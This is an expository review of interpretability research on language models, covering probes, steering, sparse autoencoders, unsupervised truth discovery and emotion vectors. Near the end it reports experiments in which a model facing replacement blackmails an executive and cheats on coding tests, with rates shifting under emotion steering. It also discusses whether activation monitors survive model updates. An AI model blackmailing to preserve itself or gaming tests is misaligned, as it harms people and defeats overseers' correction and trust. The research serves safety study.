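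Such a probe can be a useful alarm even if it detects only a correlate of cyberattacks, as long as that correlate keeps accompanying attacks in the prompts the system receives. Claiming that the model encodes the concept "cyberattack" would also require showing that the direction does not respond to correlates such as technical vocabulary.

### Brains and networks with fixed weights

A released language model's weights usually stay fixed until the next update. Until then, the same prompt produces the same activations, apart from small numerical differences, so the model has no equivalent of the drift that Schoonover and colleagues recorded in mice over 32 days. The activations for a given question change only if the text before it changes or someone modifies the model.

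Fixed weights also make it easier to find out why a readout changed. Lampinen and colleagues could return to the same point in a conversation and ask each question there separately, so no question influenced the next. An animal remembers each trial, and the exposure experiments in mice showed that testing can alter the drift the experimenter wants to measure. Over a month, an animal may also sniff harder or become calmer, and an electrode may lose one unit and pick up another. Researchers avoid these problems with a model, and they can test thousands of examples instead of about a hundred.

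Further training is the nearest counterpart to drift, and models in use undergo it often. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), Duan trained probes on two small open models to detect, among other things, harmful requests and personal information. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models and tested the probes again, in 2,520 combinations of model, layer, update and label. The share of tests in which the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 was:

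| Update | Share with a large fall |
|---|---|
| Storing numbers less precisely, to save memory | 1–3% |
| Further training (fine-tuning) | 43–54% |

Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, as daily retraining did with the mice. Duan could also repair the old probes without new labels, by realigning the new activations with the old ones. So the distinction each probe detected had usually survived, but in a different direction.

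The kind of training matters too. Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Fine-tuning Llama to speak as a historical character moved falsehoods from the character's era by only 0.05. Training a model on bad medical advice, which made it express harmful views on unrelated subjects, moved falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28 and rotated the direction that best separated true statements from false ones by about 55°.

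The comparison with the brain applies differently to changes during further training and changes during a conversation. During further training, later layers can adjust along with earlier ones, so a new pattern may take over the old one's role while an outside probe fails. Nobody could test this possibility in the mice. During a conversation, the later layers' weights do not change, so those layers cannot learn to use a reversed pattern. But they also receive information from the earlier text, which can change how they respond to the same pattern.

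Brette's first objection to neural codes applies almost unchanged to language models, because a researcher can record every activation and still not know whether the probe's designer varied the right conditions.

### Directions that change behavior

The strongest reply to doubts about probes is to alter activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's behavior changes accordingly. In the Othello network, Nanda and colleagues added a "mine" direction for a disc that belonged to the opponent, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10.

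This may be the best evidence of content among the cases so far. The probe works on new games, and the state it detects affects the network's moves. After an edit, the network predicts moves that suit the edited board rather than the actual one, as one would expect if the edited state misrepresented the game. Training also rewarded the network for predicting legal moves, and a record of the board helps explain how it succeeds, as Shea's account of representation requires. However, the researchers caused these errors artificially, and Othello is a small, closed world where they knew the correct state of every square.

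The edits also show that an intervention can work without settling which label is right. Li and colleagues had already altered the board with their nonlinear probe for black and white, and by Nanda's measure their method left 0.12 errors per position, nearly as few as the later method. On any single move, turning a black disc white is the same change as turning "mine" into "yours" or the reverse, so both interventions worked and neither could show that the first label was wrong. The evidence for "mine" and "yours" came from a simple direction that kept its meaning as the players took turns.

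A readable direction may also have no effect on behavior. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a single-layer Othello network that predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read the board from its activations, but the network did not use that information to choose moves. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that representations in language models become readable before they have causal effects.

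In full-sized language models, the best direction for reading a concept is often not the best one for changing behavior. Ying and colleagues pushed Llama 3.1 8B's activity along several truth directions while it compared correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. Most of the specialized directions made it favor the correct answer slightly more, but the general direction, which worked on every kind of statement, had the opposite effect. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studied replies that ignored what a user wanted even though a probe could detect it. Pushing along a direction from the layer where the probe worked best did not correct the replies. A direction calculated differently, from a later layer found by searching, did correct them, and the effect grew as the researchers pushed harder.

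Searching for a direction that has the desired effect again raises the problem of choosing an analysis by its results. Adding a direction strongly may also change behavior through a mechanism the model does not normally use, as strong electrical stimulation can in a brain. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) therefore treats adding a direction and removing it as tests of different properties. A change in behavior after adding it shows that the direction can control the model, while impaired behavior after removing it shows that the model depended on it.

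Neither result is guaranteed to hold in another context. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction to a model's activations just before it answered, so that pushing the activations along that direction made "Yes" more likely. On questions about chakras, the push had this effect with no prior conversation, but it made "No" more likely after a conversation about chakras. On questions about consciousness, the push had similar effects with and without a prior conversation, so a researcher who tested only that case would have missed the reversal.

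## Features found by sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what a researcher has already thought to label. Nobody found the "mine" direction in the Othello network until someone trained a probe for it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need labels. An SAE is a small network that learns a dictionary of thousands or even millions of directions, called features, from a language model's activations. It then rewrites each activity pattern as a sum of a few features.

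Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Only a few concepts should matter for any one token, so a method that breaks the model's activity into sums of a few directions might recover the concepts' directions. If so, the resulting features would be better candidates than neurons for units that encode concepts.

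### How an SAE rewrites a pattern

An SAE has two parts. The encoder gives every feature a score for the current activity pattern and sets most of the scores to zero, which leaves a sparse code. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its number in the code and adds up the results. If *x* is the pattern, *z* the code and *x̂* the reconstruction, then

*z* = *f*(*Ex* + *b*) and *x̂* = *Dz* + *c*.

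Training sets the weights *E* and *D* and the constants *b* and *c*, while *f* is the rule that sets scores to zero. The columns of *D* are the features' directions.

Suppose a model has two neurons, and an SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, the constants are zero, and the SAE keeps only the highest score. For the pattern (3, 4), the scores are 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The code is (0, 0, 5), and the decoder reconstructs the pattern exactly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). For the pattern (3, 1), the scores are 3, 1 and 2.6, so the decoder returns (3, 0), with a squared error of 1.

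An SAE that keeps a fixed number *k* of the highest scores is a TopK SAE. The original design instead sets negative scores to zero and discourages large codes through its loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …).

The first term is the squared error, and λ sets how much the size of the code counts. The code (3, 4, 0) also reconstructs (3, 4) perfectly, because 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4). But with λ = 0.1, its loss is 0.7, compared with 0.5 for (0, 0, 5), so training favors the code with one active feature. The loss does not depend on whether later layers of the language model treat (3, 4) as one thing or two.

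*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data. Odor A and reward were two such features for the imagined mouse before the reversal.

### From top inputs to a name

A feature starts out as a number in a list, and researchers name it after the inputs that activate it most. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) followed the common procedure of collecting up to 15 passages that most activated a feature and having a language model write a short description of the feature. A second copy of the model then read the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did. They scored the description by the share of correct predictions.

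A description can do well on this test and still be too broad. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) discusses a feature that the public database Neuronpedia describes as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", although its strongest activations all fall on the word "forever". If the test passages that activate the feature also contain "forever", the description will correctly predict those activations, even if "permanent" and "everlasting" don't activate the feature. As with concept cells, the name depends on which inputs the researchers examined.

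A stricter test is to change the input and check whether the feature's activity changes too. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model rewrote documents to alter whatever a feature's description mentioned. The activity of three of the most frequently targeted features changed by only 0.01, 0.09 and 0.16, on a scale where 1 means the activity disappeared. For two of them, the document's other active features changed more. The rewriting may partly explain these results, since one description was "punctuation marks like periods and apostrophes", which are hard to avoid in English.

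Measures of how understandable features are may also conflict. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted description scores to SAEs for image models and checked them in a user study. The established measures did not correlate with these scores or with one another.

### The same data with a different random seed

If features are the model's own units, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

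Features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that made the directions as similar as possible overall. They did this once with the encoder's directions and once with the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and the cosine similarity between the two directions was at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46°). Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were shared between SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

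Many of the unmatched features were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but the feature's similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only about 0.1. Training more SAEs slowly reduced the share of unmatched features. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

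Some of the disagreement may come from too little training, since longer training increased the overlap. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data from Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. But the SAE trained on 5 million tokens still came close to the reference in reconstruction and several other standard tests. Good results on those tests are therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same features.

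*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that features that are often active and have a clear meaning tend to recur between runs, while rare ones vary widely. The language model is identical in both runs, so this instability comes entirely from the SAE, unlike the drift of odor patterns in mice, which came from a change in the brain.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that better design can make features much more consistent across runs. When they trained TopK SAEs on a language model's activations, paired features from different runs had an average similarity of 0.80. This average doesn't measure the share of features that recur, so it cannot be compared directly with 30% or 42%. For example, four pairs with similarities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.65 and 0.65 also average 0.80, but only half exceed 0.7.

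Song and colleagues also identified conditions under which only one dictionary fits the data. One condition is that no two codes with at most *k* active features produce the same pattern. The three-feature dictionary above meets this condition if *k* is 1 but not if *k* is 2, because (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both produce (3, 4). TopK SAEs recovered the 16 known features of a small artificial dataset with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the original design. However, Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less consistent than the original design on real language models. The two groups used different models, dictionary sizes and measures, so it is unclear which design is more stable in practice.

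### Random networks and random dictionaries

The argument for encoding also requires that training produced the pattern. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual interpretability scores depend on a language model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. They kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent input tokens) in one set of copies and randomized them in another.

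In another control, every token received fresh random numbers each time it occurred, so the same word never entered the network in the same form twice. For the largest model, the description scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance. The trained network had a clearer advantage among the smallest models.

The control suggests why random networks do so well. Even with random weights, a network starts from much the same vector each time it processes the word "forever", so the word produces a recognizable pattern in the activations. An SAE can therefore find a "forever" feature in a network that has learned nothing.

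Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they used entropy to measure how many tokens each feature responded to. Entropy is 0 bits if all of a feature's activity falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. It rose in later layers of the trained networks but stayed lower in the random ones, where features still responded to only one or a few tokens. Training therefore does seem to produce more abstract features, but a high description score cannot show that a particular feature is one of them. This criticism of the score leaves open what the trained model has learned.

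Korznikov and colleagues did the opposite, keeping the trained language model and making parts of the SAE random. In one version, the features' decoder directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random. In the mildest version, each decoder direction could move during training, but the cosine of the angle between it and its random starting point had to stay at or above 0.8. On the usual tests, SAEs with random parts came close to fully trained ones:

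| Test | SAE with random parts | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a chosen label with one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Most of the close results came from the mildest version, in which the directions are only partly random. A direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned part of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Reconstruction fell to 0.58 with fully random decoder directions and to 0.60 with a random encoder. Only about 30% of the features with random encoder weights had description scores above 0.7.

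The result for detecting labels is the most damaging, because even fully random decoder directions did about as well as trained ones. The test picks the best feature for each label from 73,728 candidates, and with so many, some will match almost any label by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred much more often than others. Four kinds of SAE each reconstructed about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when all the directions were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a case against using them.

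### Days of the week on a circle

A stable, learned feature might still not match a concept, because a concept does not have to correspond to one direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined families of related values in Llama 3.1 8B, including days, years, ages, temperatures and colors. The activity patterns for each family lay along a curve or a curved surface, with similar values close together. The days of the week, for example, formed a loop.

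An SAE could describe the circle of days in two ways. A small group of features could work like map coordinates, all active for every day, with their relative strengths identifying the day. Or each feature could cover one stretch of the circle, such as Monday and Tuesday. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE and found an inefficient mixture of the two, with each family of concepts spread over more features than its shape required. The SAEs split "year" across several features, with none standing for it alone. Some responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

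Curves may also explain why features differ between runs. Suppose one SAE learns three features that point from the center of the circle at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another learns three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can reconstruct every day perfectly with at most two active features. But each feature in one set is at least 60° from every feature in the other, so their cosine similarity is at most 0.5. By Paulo and Belrose's rule, the two SAEs share no features.

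It is unclear how much of the real instability has this cause, and it seems unlikely to explain the feature that picked out Supreme Court citations. But Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence for this cause from Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and fall into groups whose combined directions span the same small regions in different runs. In such cases the region is a property of the model, while its division into features comes from the SAE.

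### Detecting, separating and approximating "weekend"

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of inputs it applies to and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. The paper distinguishes three increasingly strict ways the two sets can match, which the circle of days can illustrate.

Place the seven days evenly around a circle with a radius of 1, and let a feature point halfway between Saturday and Sunday. Each day's score is the cosine of its angle from that direction:

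| Day | Score |
|---|---|
| Saturday, Sunday | 0.90 |
| Friday, Monday | 0.22 |
| Thursday, Tuesday | −0.62 |
| Wednesday | −1.00 |

If the feature is active whenever the score is above 0, it responds to Saturday and Sunday but also to Friday and Monday. It *detects* the concept "weekend" because it is active for every instance. If the threshold rises to 0.5, only Saturday and Sunday activate it, so it *separates* the weekend from the other days. But it is still active for everything beyond a straight line, including patterns ten times as far from the center as any day. To *approximate* the concept, the active region must fit tightly around the weekend even where the data contain no examples, which takes several features with different boundaries, all active together.

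Some concepts cannot be picked out even by a combination of features. Suppose the patterns for the seven days lie on a circle, with the pattern for "week" at its center. In the original SAE design, every feature has a straight boundary, so any group of features that are all active for all seven days must also be active at the center. No such group can separate "day of the week" from "week", however large the dictionary. TopK SAEs can form more complicated regions because whether a feature is active also depends on other features' scores.

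Zhang and colleagues applied their framework to 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using concepts such as "begins with the letter b". For each letter, they took the most selective feature that was active for at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. Only 5% of these features roughly matched their letter. One feature for "b" was also active for "getBean" and "listBox", and many features responded to something more like "this letter near the start". A rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so testing only on held-out tokens would have missed the problem.

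Features can also miss instances. In one SAE, the feature for tokens that begin with "s" did not respond to 682 such tokens. A feature for the fragment "st" responded to 306 of them, and also to "estanding", which begins with "e".

These cases show how hard it is to apply the fifth test, whether a pattern can be wrong. The feature's response to "getBean" is an error if the feature means "begins with b", but correct if it means "b near the start". We can't tell which it means from the list of inputs that activate it, or from a good description of them, but we might be able to tell from what later layers do with the feature.

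A combination of features often matches a concept better than a single feature does. In artificial data, a concept surrounded by others had an F1 score of 0.405 with one feature and 0.887 with seven. The F1 score is high only if the features respond to most instances of the concept and to little else. With the original SAE design, a combination also best matched 13 of 15 real concepts, such as kinds of object in photographs and star ratings in reviews. When TopK SAEs were included, a single TopK feature best matched 12 of the 15. So the number of features that seems necessary to match a concept depends partly on the SAE.

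### Changing one word

A feature that encodes a concept should stay active when the wording of a text changes but its meaning does not. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) replaced one word in a text with a synonym. Depending on the model and SAE, 66 to 73% of the most active features stayed the same. Some of the changes in the rest may be legitimate, since a feature for the word "forever" should switch off when "always" replaces it. The individual features that the researchers had chosen to track did not switch on or off.

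Replacements chosen to disturb the SAE had much larger effects and could switch off most of the selected features. But probes trained on the language model's own activations could still detect, for example, whether a headline was about business, and their miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. The information was still in the model, so the failure was mainly in the SAE.

The way TopK SAEs choose features may contribute to this. In an example from *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), changing "says her brother's favorite color was" to "reveals that her brother's most cherished color was" moved one feature from 128th place to 205th. An SAE that keeps only the top 128 features would switch it off, even if its score had barely changed.

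An SAE's design also affects how its features relate to one another. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) trained SAEs of several designs on Pythia 160M in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*. Tightly constrained designs reduced the overlap between features that were active together, while more flexible ones let overlapping features reinforce each other. A relationship between two features may therefore reflect the SAE's design.

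To find changes that come from the model, researchers can keep the SAE fixed and alter the model. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) does this by storing a model's weights less precisely and measuring how the features change. Differences between SAE training runs cannot explain those changes, but a fixed SAE can still fail on an altered model for the same reason a fixed probe can.

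### Steering with features

The best defense of features is that researchers can use them to predict and change what a model does. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) holds that features get their meaning from the causal chains they take part in, which is close to Millikan's view that content depends on how a signal is used. Intervention is the natural test under this account.

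Korznikov and colleagues used an editing test of this kind. It starts with a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. Fully trained SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74, but SAEs with fully random decoder directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. The procedure is trained to choose which feature values to swap, and a large set of random directions offers many useful combinations. Success therefore shows that the selected features together carry information the model uses, but not that each feature is one of the model's own units.

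Steering with a single feature, by adding its direction to the model's activity, is often unreliable. One reason may be that it moves the activity to a region the model never learned to handle. On the circle of days, for example, adding a Thursday feature of length 1 to activity at Wednesday gives a point whose direction is halfway between the two days, but which is 1.8 times as far from the center as either, in a region that no day occupies.

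Bhalla and colleagues instead moved the activity gradually along the curve from Wednesday to Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. They got similar results for colors and temperatures. These interventions are good evidence that the model uses the curves. For these families of concepts, the curve is a better candidate than any single feature for the unit that encodes the content.

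### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activity, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends SAEs for finding concepts that researchers hadn't thought to look for. An SAE's dictionary can do this without being unique, because researchers can test each suggestion by other means. Bhalla and colleagues mention that SAEs have helped to debug language models in use and to identify possible biological markers of disease. By grouping features that tend to be active together, or that exclude one another, they also found a previously unlabeled family of features for measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing.

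The defense is weaker when a conclusion depends on a feature's absence. Some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. If about a third of the features in one SAE appear in none of eight others, then failing to find a deception feature in a single SAE is weak evidence that the model has no concept of deception.

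## Clusters and emotion directions in language models

Researchers can also look for structure in a model's activity without training an SAE. Two older methods treat each activity pattern as a point and examine how the points are spread out. K-means clustering starts with a chosen number of centers, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, called the first principal component, and then further directions at right angles to it.

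Neither k-means nor principal component analysis uses labels, so both tend to pick out whatever varies most. Suppose a model reads four movie reviews, each followed by the word "Banana" or "Shed". In each activity pattern, the first number is 1 if the review is favorable and −1 if it isn't, and the second is 3 for "Banana" and −3 for "Shed". The four patterns are (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). Each point is 1 away from its group's center if the patterns are grouped by last word, but 3 away if they are grouped by opinion, so k-means will usually group them by word. The variance is 9 along the second number and only 1 along the first, so the first principal component also separates "Banana" from "Shed". Someone who assumed that the two groups were favorable and unfavorable reviews would be right about half of the reviews.

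Ohl and colleagues could check the clusters in their gerbils' neural patterns against a category they had taught the animals, but without labels there is nothing to check clusters against.

### "Banana" and "Shed"

One reason to work without labels is to find out what a model takes to be true about questions that people cannot answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method for this called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It then subtracts the average "Yes" pattern from every "Yes" text and the average "No" pattern from every "No" text, which removes the obvious difference between them. Finally, it trains a probe to give each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", by minimizing

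loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. If *p*⁺ is 0.9 and *p*⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The method relied on the idea that few properties other than truth would behave this consistently.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can do so. Let *h* be 1 if "Banana" follows the question and 0 if "Shed" does. A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has a loss of zero, the lowest possible. The proof does not show that training will find such a probe, so they also ran experiments.

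In one experiment, the language model Chinchilla read movie reviews, and researchers tried to recover from its activity whether each review was positive or negative. CCS, PCA and k-means all did well on the unaltered reviews. The researchers then added "Banana" to a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the rest, and accuracy at telling positive from negative fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and k-means instead mostly separated the reviews by the added word. CCS did so perfectly in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's starting weights. A probe trained with labels still worked, so the model's activity still contained information about whether the reviews were positive or negative.

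No real dataset is likely to contain such an odd cue, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural one. They described a character named Alice as an expert and added a randomly chosen opinion, such as "Alice thinks it's positive". The unsupervised methods seemed to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's, but Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that the methods might have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text.

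### Later attempts to find truth without labels

CCS can find "Banana" even though the word appears in both texts of a pair, so comparing them should cancel it. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that this happens because models also have directions for combinations of properties. Let *a* be 1 for the text ending in "positive" and −1 for the text ending in "negative", and let *w* be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". If activity along some direction equals *a* × *w*, the difference between the two texts is *w* − (−*w*) = 2*w*, which reveals the word. Similarly, if *t* is 1 for a favorable review and −1 for an unfavorable one, then *a* × *t* represents truth, since it is 1 when the answer is correct and −1 when it is wrong, and the difference is 2*t*. An unsupervised method will tend to find whichever difference is larger.

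To remove the word's effect, Laurito and colleagues clustered the pairs, then subtracted the averages within each cluster. In a cluster where every text contains "Banana", *w* is always 1, so the subtraction eliminates it. With Mistral 7B, this raised accuracy from 53% to 77% for CCS and from 51% to 81% for PCA. A probe trained with labels reached 94%. But the correction does not separate the model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. Farquhar and colleagues expected this problem to persist, because a character's beliefs can be just as consistent as the truth.

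In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods and found none that worked reliably. They gave Llama 3.1 8B correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, and mentioned in the prompt that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. With political statements, nearly every method's labels matched the speaker's leaning better than factual correctness, even when the question in the prompt was about correctness.

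Canavan and colleagues explained these failures by the competing property's salience, or how prominent it is in the model. But they inferred which properties were salient from the failures themselves, so a separate measurement, such as the variance along each property's direction, would strengthen the explanation. They also warned that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods mainly when they don't have the correct answers.

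A method may also fail because the intended property hardly stands out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested its method on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was the one that mentioned the sun. Without labels, the method did no better than guessing. Labels would help here, but they don't guarantee that a method finds the right direction. Jayabahu's first probe had correct labels and still tracked the required answer instead of the truth.

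### Subtracting one average from another

Researchers looking for a known property often use a simpler method than training a probe. They average the activity over texts with the property, average it over texts without it, and subtract the second average from the first to get a difference-of-means direction. They can steer with this direction as with an SAE feature, and subtracting it from the activity weakens the property.

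The direction includes anything else that differs between the two sets. Suppose one number in a pattern rises with fear and another with darkness. If the frightening stories mostly happen at night, their average might be (4, 3), compared with (0, 0) for the other stories. The direction is then (4, 3), which has length 5. A frightening scene in daylight, with the pattern (4, 0), scores 4 × 4/5 = 3.2 along it. A peaceful night, with the pattern (0, 3), still scores 3 × 3/5 = 1.8, although nobody in it is afraid. *The Pain Axis* (2026) cites evidence that real directions can include correlated properties in this way.

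In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the characters that language models play. They asked three open models to answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost, with five different instructions per role. For each role, they averaged the activity over the responses that fit it, then applied PCA to the averages. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters to roles such as evaluator and consultant, and the model's usual Assistant character lay almost at the consultant end. The order of the roles along this component was very similar across models, with correlations above 0.92. The third component differed more, and Lu and colleagues put question marks after their names for it.

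They then built an "Assistant Axis" by subtracting the average activity over all roles from the average for the usual Assistant. Coding requests kept the models near the Assistant end. The models moved away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own workings, and this movement predicted harmful or bizarre replies. Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to identify as someone else, and strong steering often produced mystical, theatrical language. Keeping activity along the axis within its normal range reduced harmful replies without making the models less capable.

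This axis could help explain why the factuality probe reversed in Lampinen and colleagues' conversation about chakras. If the reversal comes from role-play, the probe's margin should fall as the model moves away from the Assistant and recover when the model returns.

### Directions for 171 emotions

The most detailed study of emotion directions is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", telling it not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms. They averaged the model's activity on each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, which should eliminate some unrelated properties. They called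 the results emotion vectors.

The vectors responded to the expected emotions in new documents, and k-means grouped fear with anxiety and sadness with grief. The first principal component correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of each emotion's pleasantness, and the second at 0.66 with ratings of its intensity. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.83 and 0.76 with pleasantness in two open models. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by this arrangement, since the emotion words alone might produce a similar one.

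The vectors also predicted Claude's choices between 64 activities, such as formatting tables or helping someone commit fraud. The researchers ranked the activities using Elo scores, a rating system from chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to rank higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to rank lower (−0.74). Steering toward "blissful" while Claude read an activity raised its score by an average of 212 points, enough on the usual Elo scale to turn an even choice into a 77% preference. Steering toward "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points.

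Steering had large effects on misconduct too. In one test, Claude plays a company's AI system that is about to be replaced, and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of the model because the final one recognized such tests too readily to attempt blackmail. They steered with a strength of 5% of the activity's typical size:

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
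|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

In coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when strongly steered away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when strongly steered toward it. In one example, the steered model cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate, so a person reading the text would have missed the cause.

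Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the behavior does not depend only on how pleasant the emotion is. Some of the reductions might come from disrupting the model's planning, as seems to have happened when strong steering toward "angry" made it expose the affair to the whole company. But disruption cannot easily explain why steering toward "desperate" and "calm" had opposite effects, or why each effect reversed when the researchers reversed the steering.

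### Four claims about fear

When the "afraid" vector becomes more active, someone might make any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the model's activity distinguishes texts about fear, that the model has a concept of fear, that a fear-like state guides its behavior, or that the model feels fear.

The clusters and the responses to new documents are good evidence that the activity distinguishes texts about fear from other texts. They don't show that the model groups the texts by fear, because frightening texts also tend to describe danger, and the model could be grouping them by danger instead.

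In one of Anthropic's examples, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the model's later layers, so it responds to what the number means. But since nobody in the text is terrified, the vector might stand for danger, or for the alarmed reply the model is about to give.

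Other results support the view that the vectors encode concepts of emotion. In the later layers, the vector for an emotion was nearly inactive when a user denied feeling it. When a text described two people with different emotions and later mentioned one of them again, the vector for that person's emotion became active and the vector for the other person's stayed low. A simple danger detector would not do this. Comparing someone terrified of a harmless moth with someone who is calm because they don't know about a gas leak would separate fear from danger more directly. An error would also be informative, for instance if the model treated a calm character as frightened and continued the story accordingly.

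Steering is the main evidence that a fear-like state guides behavior, but its strongest results are for desperation and calm. Steering toward "afraid" made Claude's replies harsher. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, apparently because the model expressed fewer moral doubts. Fear and nervousness may therefore reduce some kinds of misconduct.

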